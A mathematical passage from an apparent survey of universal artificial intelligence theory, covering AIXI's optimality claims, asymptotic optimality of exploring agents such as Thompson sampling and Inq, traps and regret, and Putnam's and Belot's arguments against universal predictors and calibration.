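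Leike and Hutter show that the measure can also favour any computable policy, even one that does nothing, because some universal prior brings that policy's score as close as desired to the maximum. Even under a fixed prior, some computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. With $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, the first 459 steps carry more than 99% of the discount weight, so a policy that looks up AIXI's actions for those steps in a finite table and then repeats one action forever scores within 0.01 of AIXI. No general method can compute such tables, but each one is finite, so some program contains it.

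The second property is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. AIXI has this property because a policy that beat it in this way would have a higher average under any positive weights, and AIXI has the highest average under its own weights.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one that always presses a button known to give no reward, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a policy ρ does better than a policy π in some environment, then the two policies choose different actions at some history that both can reach, and ρ does better from there. Another environment reproduces the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment, π does better than ρ. The environment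 depends only on one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π is not.

### What current claims of optimality mean

Recent accounts of AIXI still call it optimal, in senses that are easy to misread. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. It specifies that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward under the universal prior, but not the highest reward in every individual environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes AIXI as Pareto optimal and self-optimising. Self-optimising means that AIXI approaches the best achievable value if some sequence of policies does so in every environment in the class, starting from the histories AIXI reaches.

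| Claim | What it concerns | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior (Genewein and colleagues) | Average value, or Legg–Hutter intelligence | The average must use AIXI's own weights |
| Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction errors on average (Genewein and colleagues) | Prediction | For an agent, it covers only the actions taken |
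| AIXI is Pareto optimal (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*) | Comparison in every environment separately | Every policy has the property |
| AIXI is self-optimising (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*) | Asymptotic optimality, under a condition | The class of all computable environments does not meet the condition |
| AIXI could behave optimally in any computable environment (*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*) | Asymptotic optimality | Orseau's theorem rules it out |

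Genewein and colleagues also write that AIXI is guaranteed to eventually outperform more specialised algorithms as a set of tasks becomes broader and approaches the Legg–Hutter measure. This is true if the measure weights tasks as AIXI's own prior does. Covering more tasks is not enough to guarantee it, because a measure based on a different universal prior also covers every computable task and can rank AIXI near the bottom.

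Their description of exploration needs a similar qualification. They say that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. In the two-button example, however, the agent never explores, although it remains quite uncertain about what the right button does. It only needs to be confident that trying the button would lower its expected total reward.

For AIXI, the choice of universal machine can matter even in the limit, because an agent with the dogmatic prior never collects the data that would correct that prior. The common view that this choice is irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice, is correct for predicting a computable source.

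*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AIXI's lack of asymptotic optimality to badly chosen priors. A better prior can avoid dogmatism, but by Orseau's theorem no universal prior makes AIXI asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The paper also suggests adding an exploration component, which changes the policy rather than the prior. If exploration makes the agent take actions that are worse under its prior, the agent is no longer optimal under that prior, which is the only kind of optimality AIXI has by definition.

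## Environment classes that can and cannot be learned by acting

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, but a Bayesian agent can succeed in smaller classes. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if some policy succeeds in every environment of a countable class, the Bayesian policy for that class does too.

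### When the Bayesian agent succeeds

Let $\pi_\xi$ be the Bayesian policy, μ the true environment and π any other policy. Since $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value, its weighted average shortfall is no larger than that of π:

$$w_\mu \big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big) \le \sum_\nu w_\nu \big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big) \le \sum_\nu w_\nu \big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi}_\nu\big).$$

The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative. For example, if π comes within 0.001 of the optimum in every environment and the true environment has weight 0.01, the Bayesian policy comes within 0.1 of the optimum there. If the shortfall of π tends to zero in each environment, the right-hand side also tends to zero, and so does the Bayesian policy's shortfall in μ.

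The same argument works for values after a long history if posterior weights replace prior weights and the posterior weight of μ stays bounded away from zero. This condition holds with probability one because, by the supermartingale argument used for prediction, the ratio of the mixture to the truth has a finite limit.

The theorem's condition is strict because π has to do well from the histories that the Bayesian agent reaches. In the earlier two-button example, the left button gives a reward of 0.5, and the first press of the right button brings 0.9 for ever in environment A and 0 for ever in B. The Bayesian agent, with weights 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, presses only the left button. From any such history, a policy has to press the right button soon to do well in A, but doing so makes it do badly in B. If $q$ is the expected share of the discount weight that remains when a policy first presses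 the right button, its shortfall is $0.4(1-q)$ in A and $0.5q$ in B, so every policy falls short by at least 0.22 in one of the two environments.

The class of all computable environments does not meet the condition because it contains both A and B. But pressing the right button immediately is strongly asymptotically optimal in both, so Lattimore and Hutter call self-optimisation a substantially stronger property than strong asymptotic optimality.

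Hutter's main example of a class that can be learned by acting is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest observation and action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps can act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimate the transition probabilities and then follow the best policy for its estimates. The random phase takes up a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of its lifetime, and the estimates have errors of about the same size. For a lifetime of a million steps, the agent takes 10,000 random steps and loses around 0.01 from the random phase and another 0.01 from estimation errors, up to constants.

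With discounting, the random phase must become negligible relative to the agent's horizon, so Hutter requires $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t \to 1$. This holds for $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ but not for geometric discounting, where ten steps of exploration account for the same share of the remaining weight whenever they occur.

### Deterministic computable environments

Lattimore and Hutter found that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. For any computable policy, there is an environment in this class that simulates the policy and gives reward 0 for the action the policy takes and 1 for any other. The policy then earns nothing, although a reward of 1 is available at every step.

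They left open whether a random number generator would help, though they thought it unlikely. It does not help a policy whose action probabilities are computable. With two actions, the environment can estimate these probabilities to within 0.01 and give reward 1 only for an action whose probability is at most 0.51. The policy's value then never exceeds 0.51, while the optimal value is 1. An agent that succeeds in all computable environments must therefore be incomputable.

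This argument does not apply to incomputable policies, because the environment in which they fail would be incomputable too. They still have to explore, which reduces their reward. Suppose the left button gives 1/2 and the right one gives 0, with $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$. When a deterministic policy is about to press the right button three times in a row, its value is at most about 0.36, while the optimal value is 1/2. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can therefore do this only finitely often.

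We now change the environment after the last such occasion, so that pressing the right button three times in a row earns a reward of 1 for the third press and every later press of that button. The policy never unlocks this reward, so it earns at most 1/2, while a value of 0.81 is available. Lattimore and Hutter use this argument to show that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

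A sufficiently far-sighted agent cannot achieve even weak optimality. With $\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so unlocking the reward may require pressing the right button from some step $t$ until step $2t$. Suppose each such press subtracts 1/4 from that step's reward. If a policy completes such a run infinitely often, its average value over the first $2t$ steps repeatedly falls at least 1/64 below the optimum. If it eventually stops doing so, it may miss a reward that would have raised its value from 1/2 to at least 5/8.

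With geometric discounting, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $k$ it also starts, with probability $1/k$, a burst of about $\log k$ random actions. It makes only about a hundred random moves in the first million steps, but new bursts keep occurring and eventually become longer than any fixed horizon.

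The agent changes its hypothesis only finitely often, because the true environment is on the list. If acting on its final hypothesis kept the average shortfall away from zero, then with probability one, infinitely many bursts would start at steps where the shortfall is large. During each burst, the random actions have a fixed positive chance of copying the truly optimal policy for a whole horizon. Eventually they would do so, and the result would refute the hypothesis, contradicting the assumption that it was final.

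This agent is incomputable because no program can list the class or always find the first environment that fits. For a smaller class that a program can list, a program with a random number generator can run the agent. One such class consists of finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

### Four ways to explore

An optimistic agent assumes that it is in the best environment it has not yet ruled out. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies this rule for finite classes and geometric discounting. In the deterministic case, the agent picks the environment in which it could achieve the highest value and follows that environment's optimal policy until its percepts contradict that environment. After finitely many contradictions, the agent stays with one environment. It then achieves the value predicted for that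 environment, which is at least the true environment's optimal value, so it acts optimally.

On the scale from 0 to 1, its shortfall exceeds ε at no more than

$$\frac{N \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where $N$ is the number of environments. With ten environments, $\gamma = 0.9$ and ε = 0.01, that is 460 steps. When percepts are random, the agent discards an environment once its probability for the percepts falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest in the class. It may discard the true one, but with ten environments and $z = 0.001$ it succeeds with probability at least 0.991. Sunehag and Hutter also extend the method to some infinite classes that finitely many environments can approximate to any accuracy.

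Optimism can fail in other infinite classes. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 1/2, and for each $k$ the class includes an environment in which the right button gives 1 from step $k$ onwards. If the right button never gives a reward, an optimistic agent still presses it forever, because the class always contains an environment, consistent with everything the agent has seen, in which that button is about to start giving 1.

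BayesExp measures learning by information gain, the relative entropy of its new posterior weights from its old ones. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), it follows the Bayesian policy unless the expected gain from the most informative policy exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, in which case it explores for one effective horizon. The threshold slowly falls to zero. In the example with A and B, pressing the right button reveals which is true and has an expected gain of 0.67, while pressing the left one gains nothing. BayesExp therefore presses the right button once the threshold is below 0.67, even though this lowers its expected reward.

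If the prior has finite entropy, BayesExp can gain only a finite amount of information, so it explores less and less often. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems, needs no measure of information. The agent draws an environment at random according to its posterior weights, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. If the weights on A and B are 0.4 and 0.6, the agent presses the right button as soon as it draws A, which happens within ten draws with probability 0.994.

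Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that, for any countable class and any discount function, the expected shortfall tends to zero. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. The posterior weight of the true environment μ does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps trying μ's optimal policy $\pi^*_\mu$. An environment ρ that also keeps its weight must agree with μ about the results of this policy and of its own optimal policy $\pi^*_\rho$, since the agent keeps trying both. At late times, therefore,

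$$V^*_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \le V^*_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu,$$

so following ρ's optimal policy is nearly optimal in μ.

The strongest guarantee belongs to an agent called Inq, short for "inquisitive". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built it around expeditions, which are plans for the next $m$ steps that maximise expected information gain. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those it could have begun at earlier steps. It takes the next action of a given $m$-step expedition with probability

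$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, G\Big\},$$

where $G$ is the expected information gain and η a constant. Otherwise it takes the Bayesian policy's action.

Inq never commits to a whole expedition, so to complete a three-step one it has to choose that expedition in three separate draws, each with a probability of at most 1/36. The expected information gain from expeditions of any fixed length still tends to zero, because otherwise Inq would complete such expeditions again and again and learn more than the prior's finite entropy allows. Inq therefore comes to correctly predict the results of every course of action over any fixed number of steps. Its exploration probability also tends to zero, so its value approaches the optimum with probability one. The proof requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting.

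| Agent | Class of environments | Discounting | Asymptotic optimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random bursts | All deterministic computable | Geometric | Weak |
| Optimistic | Finite, deterministic | Geometric | Exactly optimal after a finite time |
| Optimistic | Finite, random percepts | Geometric | Strong, except with a small chosen probability |
| BayesExp | All computable | Horizon grows more slowly than age | Weak |
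| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | Any | In mean |
| Inq | All computable | Bounded horizon | Strong |

Optimality in mean does not imply weak asymptotic optimality, although Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Suppose the shortfall is 1/2 from step $2^i$ to step $2^{i+1}$ with probability $1/i$, independently for each $i$, and zero otherwise. The expected shortfall then tends to zero. But with probability one, infinitely many stretches have shortfall 1/2, and at the end of each the average shortfall so far is at least about 1/4.

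### Why randomising makes strong optimality possible

Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, although Lattimore and Hutter write that no agent can be. Their theorem does not cover policies that randomise, as Inq's does, because they define a policy as a function from histories to single actions. The choice of class does not explain the difference, since Inq's class includes every deterministic computable environment.

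The proof relies on the policy being deterministic. When a deterministic policy is about to press the right button three times, the presses are certain, so its value is already low. Just before three such presses, a randomised policy may have only a small probability of making even one. Suppose it presses the right button with probability $1/\ln t$ at each step $t$. The probability that it makes three presses in a row starting at step $t$ is then about $1/(\ln t)^3$. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so with probability one the policy makes three presses in a row infinitely often and would unlock any hidden reward. But its shortfall at step $t$ is only about $0.5/\ln t$, which is 0.036 at step one million and tends to zero.

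If the policy pressed the right button with probability $1/t$ instead of $1/\ln t$, it would still press it infinitely often, but twice in a row only finitely often. Even $1/\ln t$ is too small if the right button can unlock the reward only at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. The probability of pressing it halves from each of these steps to the next, so the policy may miss every opportunity. Inq avoids this problem because its exploration probability depends on how much there is to learn at each step.

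### Traps and regret

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Regret compares it with the best policy from the start. After $m$ steps, the regret of π in μ is

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big],$$

without discounting. An agent learns in this sense if its regret is sublinear, meaning that $R_m/m$ tends to zero.

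Traps can make sublinear regret impossible. Suppose that pressing one button first gives reward 1 forever, pressing the other first gives reward 0 forever, and two environments differ only in which button is which. Any policy has at least an even chance of pressing the wrong button in at least one of them, so its regret there over $m$ steps is at least $m/2$. Every policy is still strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, because actions after the first press don't affect the reward.

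Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, exclude traps with a condition called recoverability. An environment ν is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_t)\big] \Big| \to 0.$$

In a recoverable environment, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy has almost the same prospects as one that has followed the optimal policy all along. Under mild conditions on the discount function, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret in these environments.

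Recoverability depends on discounting. Suppose an agent can always walk back to a place where the reward is 1, but may be up to ten steps away from it. With $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, a ten-step walk loses the agent 65% of the remaining value at any time step, so this environment is not recoverable. With $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows, and at step one million the same walk loses only about 0.5%.

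Leike points out that without recoverability, even the policy that maximises discounted reward in a known environment can have linear regret. For example, let $\gamma_t = 0.5^t$, and suppose the first action chooses between a reward of 0.55 at every step and a reward of 1 once followed by 0.2 forever. The second option has the higher discounted value, 0.6 against 0.55, but it earns 0.35 less than the first at every later step.

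### Curiosity and destruction

An asymptotically optimal agent cannot avoid traps by being careful. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves this for any environment where the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 at late times (the "No Heaven" assumption).

They first show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent takes an action infinitely often if it has infinitely many opportunities to do so. Suppose instead that it takes such an action only $n$ times. Consider an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent takes that action for the $(n+1)$th time, and from then on gives reward 1 for ever. This environment is computable if the true one is and if programs can recognise the opportunities. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it never takes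 the action again in the second. At each later opportunity there, it could get a value of 1 by taking the action, but its own value stays lower by some margin, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. By induction, the agent also carries out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often.

Suppose that a recognisable situation keeps recurring from which some computable plan of fixed length would bring about an event, such as the agent's destruction, with a probability of at least 1%. The agent carries out this plan infinitely often. It has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 separate attempts, and no chance of surviving infinitely many. So with probability one, any such event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no such situation keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", since a capable agent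 in the real world could normally do so. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove a similar result about situations that recur with positive frequency.

The theorem also applies to welcome events, and it implies no harm in environments where destruction was never possible. It also makes AIXI's failure to explore easier to defend. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that exploring is not worth the risk, just as one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough but never tested it.

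The agent Mentee is designed for the more modest goal of eventually doing at least as well as a mentor. It explores only by letting the mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee achieves this goal, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. The mentor need not be close to optimal, but it must be trusted not to take dangerous actions.

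### Generic environments defeat every policy

Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but there are only countably many of these. Belot proved that every predictor fails to learn a generic source. The following proof, which is not in his paper, adapts his method to acting.

Assume there are finitely many actions, at least two, and finitely many percepts, with rewards that include 0 and 1. An environment is a table of probabilities for the next percept, given every history and action. In the product topology, two environments are close if their tables nearly agree for all histories up to some long length. A specification fixes the entries for the first $k$ steps to within some tolerance. Nowhere dense sets are then defined as they were for sources. Baire's theorem holds in this space, so the space itself is not meagre.

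The claim is that for every policy π, randomised or not, the environments in which π is weakly asymptotically optimal form a meagre set when $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ with $0 < \gamma < 1$.

The neglected action after a history is the one π is least likely to take, so π takes it with probability at most 1/2. Let $H$ be large enough that $\gamma^H \le \tfrac1{12}$; for $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 24$ is enough. For any $n \ge 2k$, we can tighten a specification for the first $k$ steps by adding a requirement for every step from $k+1$ to $n+H$. After every history, the neglected action must give reward 1 with probability above 0.99, and every other action must give reward 0 with probability above 0.99.

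Consider any environment ν that meets the new specification, and any history $h_t$ with $k < t \le n$. Always taking the neglected action is worth at least $0.99(1-\gamma^H)$. The policy π expects at most 0.51 at each of the next $H$ steps and at most 1 at each step after that. Therefore

$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \ge 0.99(1-\gamma^H) - 0.51(1-\gamma^H) - \gamma^H \ge 0.48\cdot\tfrac{11}{12} - \tfrac1{12} > \tfrac14.$$

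This holds at every step from $k+1$ to $n$. These steps make up at least half of the first $n$, so the average shortfall over the first $n$ steps is above 1/8, whatever the agent and the environment have done.

Let $A_j$ be the set of environments in which, for every $n \ge j$, the average shortfall over the first $n$ steps is at most 1/8 on at least one history. Because we can choose $n$ as large as we like, we can tighten any specification so that the average shortfall exceeds 1/8 on every history for some $n \ge j$. No member of $A_j$ meets the tightened specification, so $A_j$ is nowhere dense. If π is weakly asymptotically optimal in ν, the average shortfall tends to zero on at least one infinite history. It stays below 1/8 on that history from some step $j$ onwards, so ν belongs to $A_j$. The environments in which π is weakly asymptotically optimal therefore lie in the union of the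 sets $A_j$, which is meagre because it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

Strong optimality and optimality in mean also fail generically, because in a generic environment the shortfall exceeds 1/4 on every history at infinitely many steps. The proof also works for non-geometric discount functions, provided some weight always remains, because we can extend the altered block until it covers nearly all the remaining weight. A countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so in a generic environment AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and every computable policy all fail.

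The computable environments, like the computable sources, form a meagre set, so the theorem is compatible with Inq's guarantee, just as Belot's theorem is compatible with Solomonoff's guarantee.

Traps do not cause this failure, since a reward close to 1 is available during the altered blocks whatever the agent did before. But recoverable environments also form a meagre set, at least with geometric discounting. However the first $k$ steps are specified, the environment can be continued so that the action at step $k+1$ decides whether the next $n$ steps bring reward 1 or reward 0. A generic environment contains infinitely many such forks, with longer and longer consequences, so it is not recoverable.

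## Sequences chosen to defeat the predictor

In a generic environment, every policy fails even without an adversary. An adversary can also choose data specifically to make a predictor fail. How badly the predictor fails depends on what the adversary is allowed to choose and what it knows.

The weakest adversary picks a source from the predictor's class, and the data are then sampled from that source. Solomonoff's theorem covers every computable source, so $M$ still converges with probability one. The adversary can only slow convergence by choosing a source with a small prior weight $w$, because the error bound grows with $\ln(1/w)$. If a class has $N$ equally weighted sources, the bound on the expected sum of squared errors is $\tfrac12 \ln N$ for each source, or about 3.5 when $N = 1000$. In an infinite class, the bound has no finite maximum, and the adversary can delay $M$'s learning for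 any finite number of steps.

A stronger adversary may fix any sequence in advance, computable or not. The strongest sees each forecast before choosing the next bit. These two are equally powerful against a predictor that does not randomise, because the predictor's rule determines its forecast after every string. An adversary who knows the rule could therefore fix in advance the same sequence that the strongest adversary would produce bit by bit.

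### Putnam's diagonal argument

The watching adversary can always choose a bit that the predictor gave probability at most 1/2. Putnam used this strategy in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define how strongly any body of data confirms a prediction. Putnam argued that such a definition would amount to a design for a learning machine, which should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern.

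No predictor meets both conditions, because the sequence chosen in this way against a computable predictor is itself computable. A program that can only approximate the forecasts can still choose a bit to which the predictor assigns probability below 0.51. The predictor therefore never becomes confident of the bit that actually comes next. Against Laplace's rule, for example, an adversary who chooses 0 when there is a tie produces 010101…, and the rule's forecasts approach 1/2.

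Carnap replied that some computable patterns are not worth considering. He said that no physicist would take seriously Putnam's example, a law about the prime-numbered positions. He wanted to consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Without randomness, these laws produce only sequences that eventually repeat. A program can list all such sequences, so a computable mixture can learn them. The diagonal sequence against that mixture never starts repeating, so it lies outside the class.

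Putnam thought scientists could meet both conditions by predicting with the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually adopt it for good. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, objects that the proposals come from outside the method. If the method included its own list of hypotheses, either the list would omit some computable pattern or no program could produce the list. A Bayesian mixture that takes its hypotheses from outside has a similar guarantee, so Putnam's diagonal argument gives no reason to prefer his method.

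By Solomonoff's theorem, $M$ learns every computable sequence, so $M$ cannot be computable. The diagonal sequence against $M$ cannot be computable either, because $M$ never learns it. The sequence is limit computable, however. After any string, some machines in the mixture never output another bit, so $M$'s two next-bit probabilities sum to less than 1 and at least one of them is below 1/2. A program with an oracle for the halting problem can approximate both until it finds one below 1/2, and anything computable with this oracle is limit computable.

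### A guarantee for every sequence

One guarantee survives even the watching adversary. If a predictor gives probability $p$ to the bit that occurs, its log loss at that step is $\log_2(1/p)$, measured in bits. A fair coin always loses one bit per step. Since the successive probabilities multiply, a predictor ρ loses $\log_2(1/\rho(x))$ in total on a string $x$. If ν has weight $w$ in the mixture ξ, domination gives

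$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)} = \log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac1w.$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret relative to ν. The bound holds on every sequence and at every step. The total log loss of $M$ can therefore never exceed that of a computable predictor with weight $2^{-20}$ by more than 20 bits, whoever chooses the data. The proof of Solomonoff's bound averages the same inequality over data from the source.

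Each bit of the diagonal sequence has probability below 1/2 under $M$, so $M$ loses more than one bit at every step. But the fair coin is in $M$'s class, so the excess over one bit per step has a finite sum, and $M$'s probabilities for the bits that occur converge to 1/2. If the fair coin has weight $2^{-10}$, at most 65 of these probabilities are below 0.45. No computable predictor does much better, since its total loss can be lower than $M$'s by at most a constant number of bits. $M$ gives the first $n$ bits a probability below $2^{-n}$, so by Levin's criterion the sequence is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin, meaning that no effective test can distinguish it from coin flips.

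In general, though, low regret does not imply convergence. Take a mixture of two coins that land on 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, with equal weights. If the data contain $d$ more 1s than 0s, the mixture's probability for a 1 is

$$\frac{\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\cdot 2^{d}}{1 + 2^{d}}.$$

An adversary can begin with five 1s, which raise the forecast to 0.66. Ten 0s then lower it to 0.34, ten 1s raise it to 0.66 again, and so on for ever. Longer runs bring the forecast arbitrarily close to 1/3 and 2/3 in turn. The predictor's regret relative to either coin still never exceeds $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The forecast can keep swinging despite this bound because both coins predict the data badly. In the sequence with runs of ten, each coin has a log loss of about 21.7 bits on every twenty symbols, compared with 20 bits for a fair coin.

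Sterkenburg notes that a mixture may not converge to the right answer on a sequence even if some predictor in its class does. Suppose every symbol is a 1. Predictor A gives a 1 probability $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$, which tends to 1. Predictor B gives it probability 1/2 at steps 4, 16, 64 and so on, and probability 1 at all other steps. After $n$ steps, A has given the data probability $1/(n+1)$, while B has given them at least $1/\sqrt n$. In an equal mixture, B's weight therefore tends to 1, and the mixture's probability for a 1 returns to about 1/2 at every power of four. At step 1,024 it is 0.51. These errors continue forever, though they become ever rarer, as the regret bound requires.

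The constant bound depends on log loss, because Bayes' rule adjusts the weights by the same probabilities that log loss scores. Suppose instead that a forecast $p$ of the bit $x$ has the squared loss $(p-x)^2$. Every tenth bit is a 0 and the rest are 1s, and the mixture contains two coins that land on 1 with probabilities 0.999 and 0.7. Every ten bits multiply the second coin's weight relative to the first's by about 12, because the first coin gives a 0 a probability of only 0.001. The mixture converges to the second coin, whose average squared loss is 0.13, although the first coin's is only 0.10. The mixture's regret therefore grows by about 0.03 per step. Multiplying each weight by $e^{-\text{loss}/2}$ instead of using Bayes' rule restores a constant bound on the regret, $2\ln(1/w)$, because $e^{-(p-x)^2/2}$ is a concave function of $p$ between 0 and 1.

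A learner that makes outright guesses must randomize as well as reweight the rules to keep its regret small. An adversary watching a deterministic learner can make every guess wrong, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. The learner's regret relative to the better rule is then at least $n/2$ after $n$ guesses. A learner that guesses at random, with suitable weights on the two rules, has an expected regret of at most $\sqrt{n \ln 2 / 2}$, or about 59 more mistakes than the better rule in 10,000 guesses. This bound holds only if the adversary cannot see the random draw before choosing the bit.

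### Universal optimality

The regret bound suggests a more modest goal for a universal predictor. Hans Reichenbach held that we cannot show in advance that induction will succeed, but might be able to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. The mixture of all computable measures comes close to meeting this standard, because on every sequence its log loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. But the mixture is not computable, so it does not count as a possible method if only computable predictors do.

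Levin's semimeasures only partly solve this problem. $M$ is lower semicomputable and dominates every member of its own class, but its forecasts are not lower semicomputable, as Leike and Hutter first showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that adapts Putnam's argument, starting from the supposition that a program could approximate $M$'s forecasts from below.

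1. Start with a run of 1s. The sequence 1111… is computable, so $M$'s probability for another 1 eventually exceeds 1/2. Because the approximations only rise, the program can confirm this when it happens.
2. Add a 0 at that point, then continue with 1s until the program again confirms a probability above 1/2. It will, because the data so far followed by 1s for ever are also a computable sequence.
3. Repeat this for ever.

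The result is a computable sequence in which $M$ gives infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2. This contradicts Solomonoff's theorem, so no such program exists.

$M$'s forecasts are limit computable, so the possible methods could include every limit-computable predictor. $M$'s regret is then unbounded, because one of these predictors gives probability 1 to each bit of the diagonal sequence against $M$ and has zero loss, while $M$ loses more than one bit per step. The same argument applies at every higher level, with stronger oracles. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

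A computable approximation to $M$ is not universal either, and two such approximations need not converge to the same predictions, even when the source is computable. Sterkenburg reports that *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this fact against two common defences of the theory. Anyone who answers the objection that $M$ is incomputable by switching to an approximation can no longer say that the choice of universal machine stops mattering in the limit.

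### Calibration

Calibration, in Belot's sense, is a weaker requirement than convergence. It requires only that forecasts of at least 1/2 and forecasts below 1/2 each match the frequencies on average. As we saw, Bayesian forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid considered this result destructive to the theory of coherence, which holds that consistent credences are sufficient for rationality.

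Oakes (1985) showed that no forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. In a simple proof, it snows exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. The forecasts are then too low by more than 1/2 on every snowy day and too high by at least 1/2 on every other day. Against Laplace's rule, this weather is again 010101…, and the forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …. Their long-run average equals the frequency of snow, but they are not calibrated, because it never snows when the forecast is exactly 1/2 and always snows when it is slightly lower.

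The normalised universal mixture fails in the same way. When the weather is chosen against it, its forecasts converge to 1/2 by the regret argument, but it snows exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Someone who forecasts 1/2 every day is calibrated on the same data, because the sequence is Martin-Löf random and half of its days are snowy. That person's total log loss is lower than the mixture's by at most a constant, so this kind of calibration failure is weak evidence about the quality of the forecasts.

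Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that uncountably many sequences each defeat every computable forecaster, and he concluded that such sequences are as normal as any others. Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the set of these sequences probability zero. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, answered that the set is nevertheless comeagre, because it is the intersection of countably many comeagre sets, one for each computable forecaster. Both claims are true. Belot also accepts that the result poses no special problem for a pragmatic statistician.

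### Randomised forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster who randomises can guarantee calibration for any sequence of outcomes. Their paper circulated as a report in 1991 and was published in 1998. Many journals rejected it without review because the result "cannot be true", according to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022).

Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker. Each day the forecaster announces one of the $N$ numbers $\tfrac{1}{2N}, \tfrac{3}{2N}, \dots, \tfrac{2N-1}{2N}$. The rainmaker may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must choose the weather without seeing that day's random draw. After $T$ days the calibration error is

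$$K_T = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\big|\bar a(d) - d\big|,$$

where $n(d)$ is the number of days with forecast $d$ and $\bar a(d)$ is the frequency of rain on those days.

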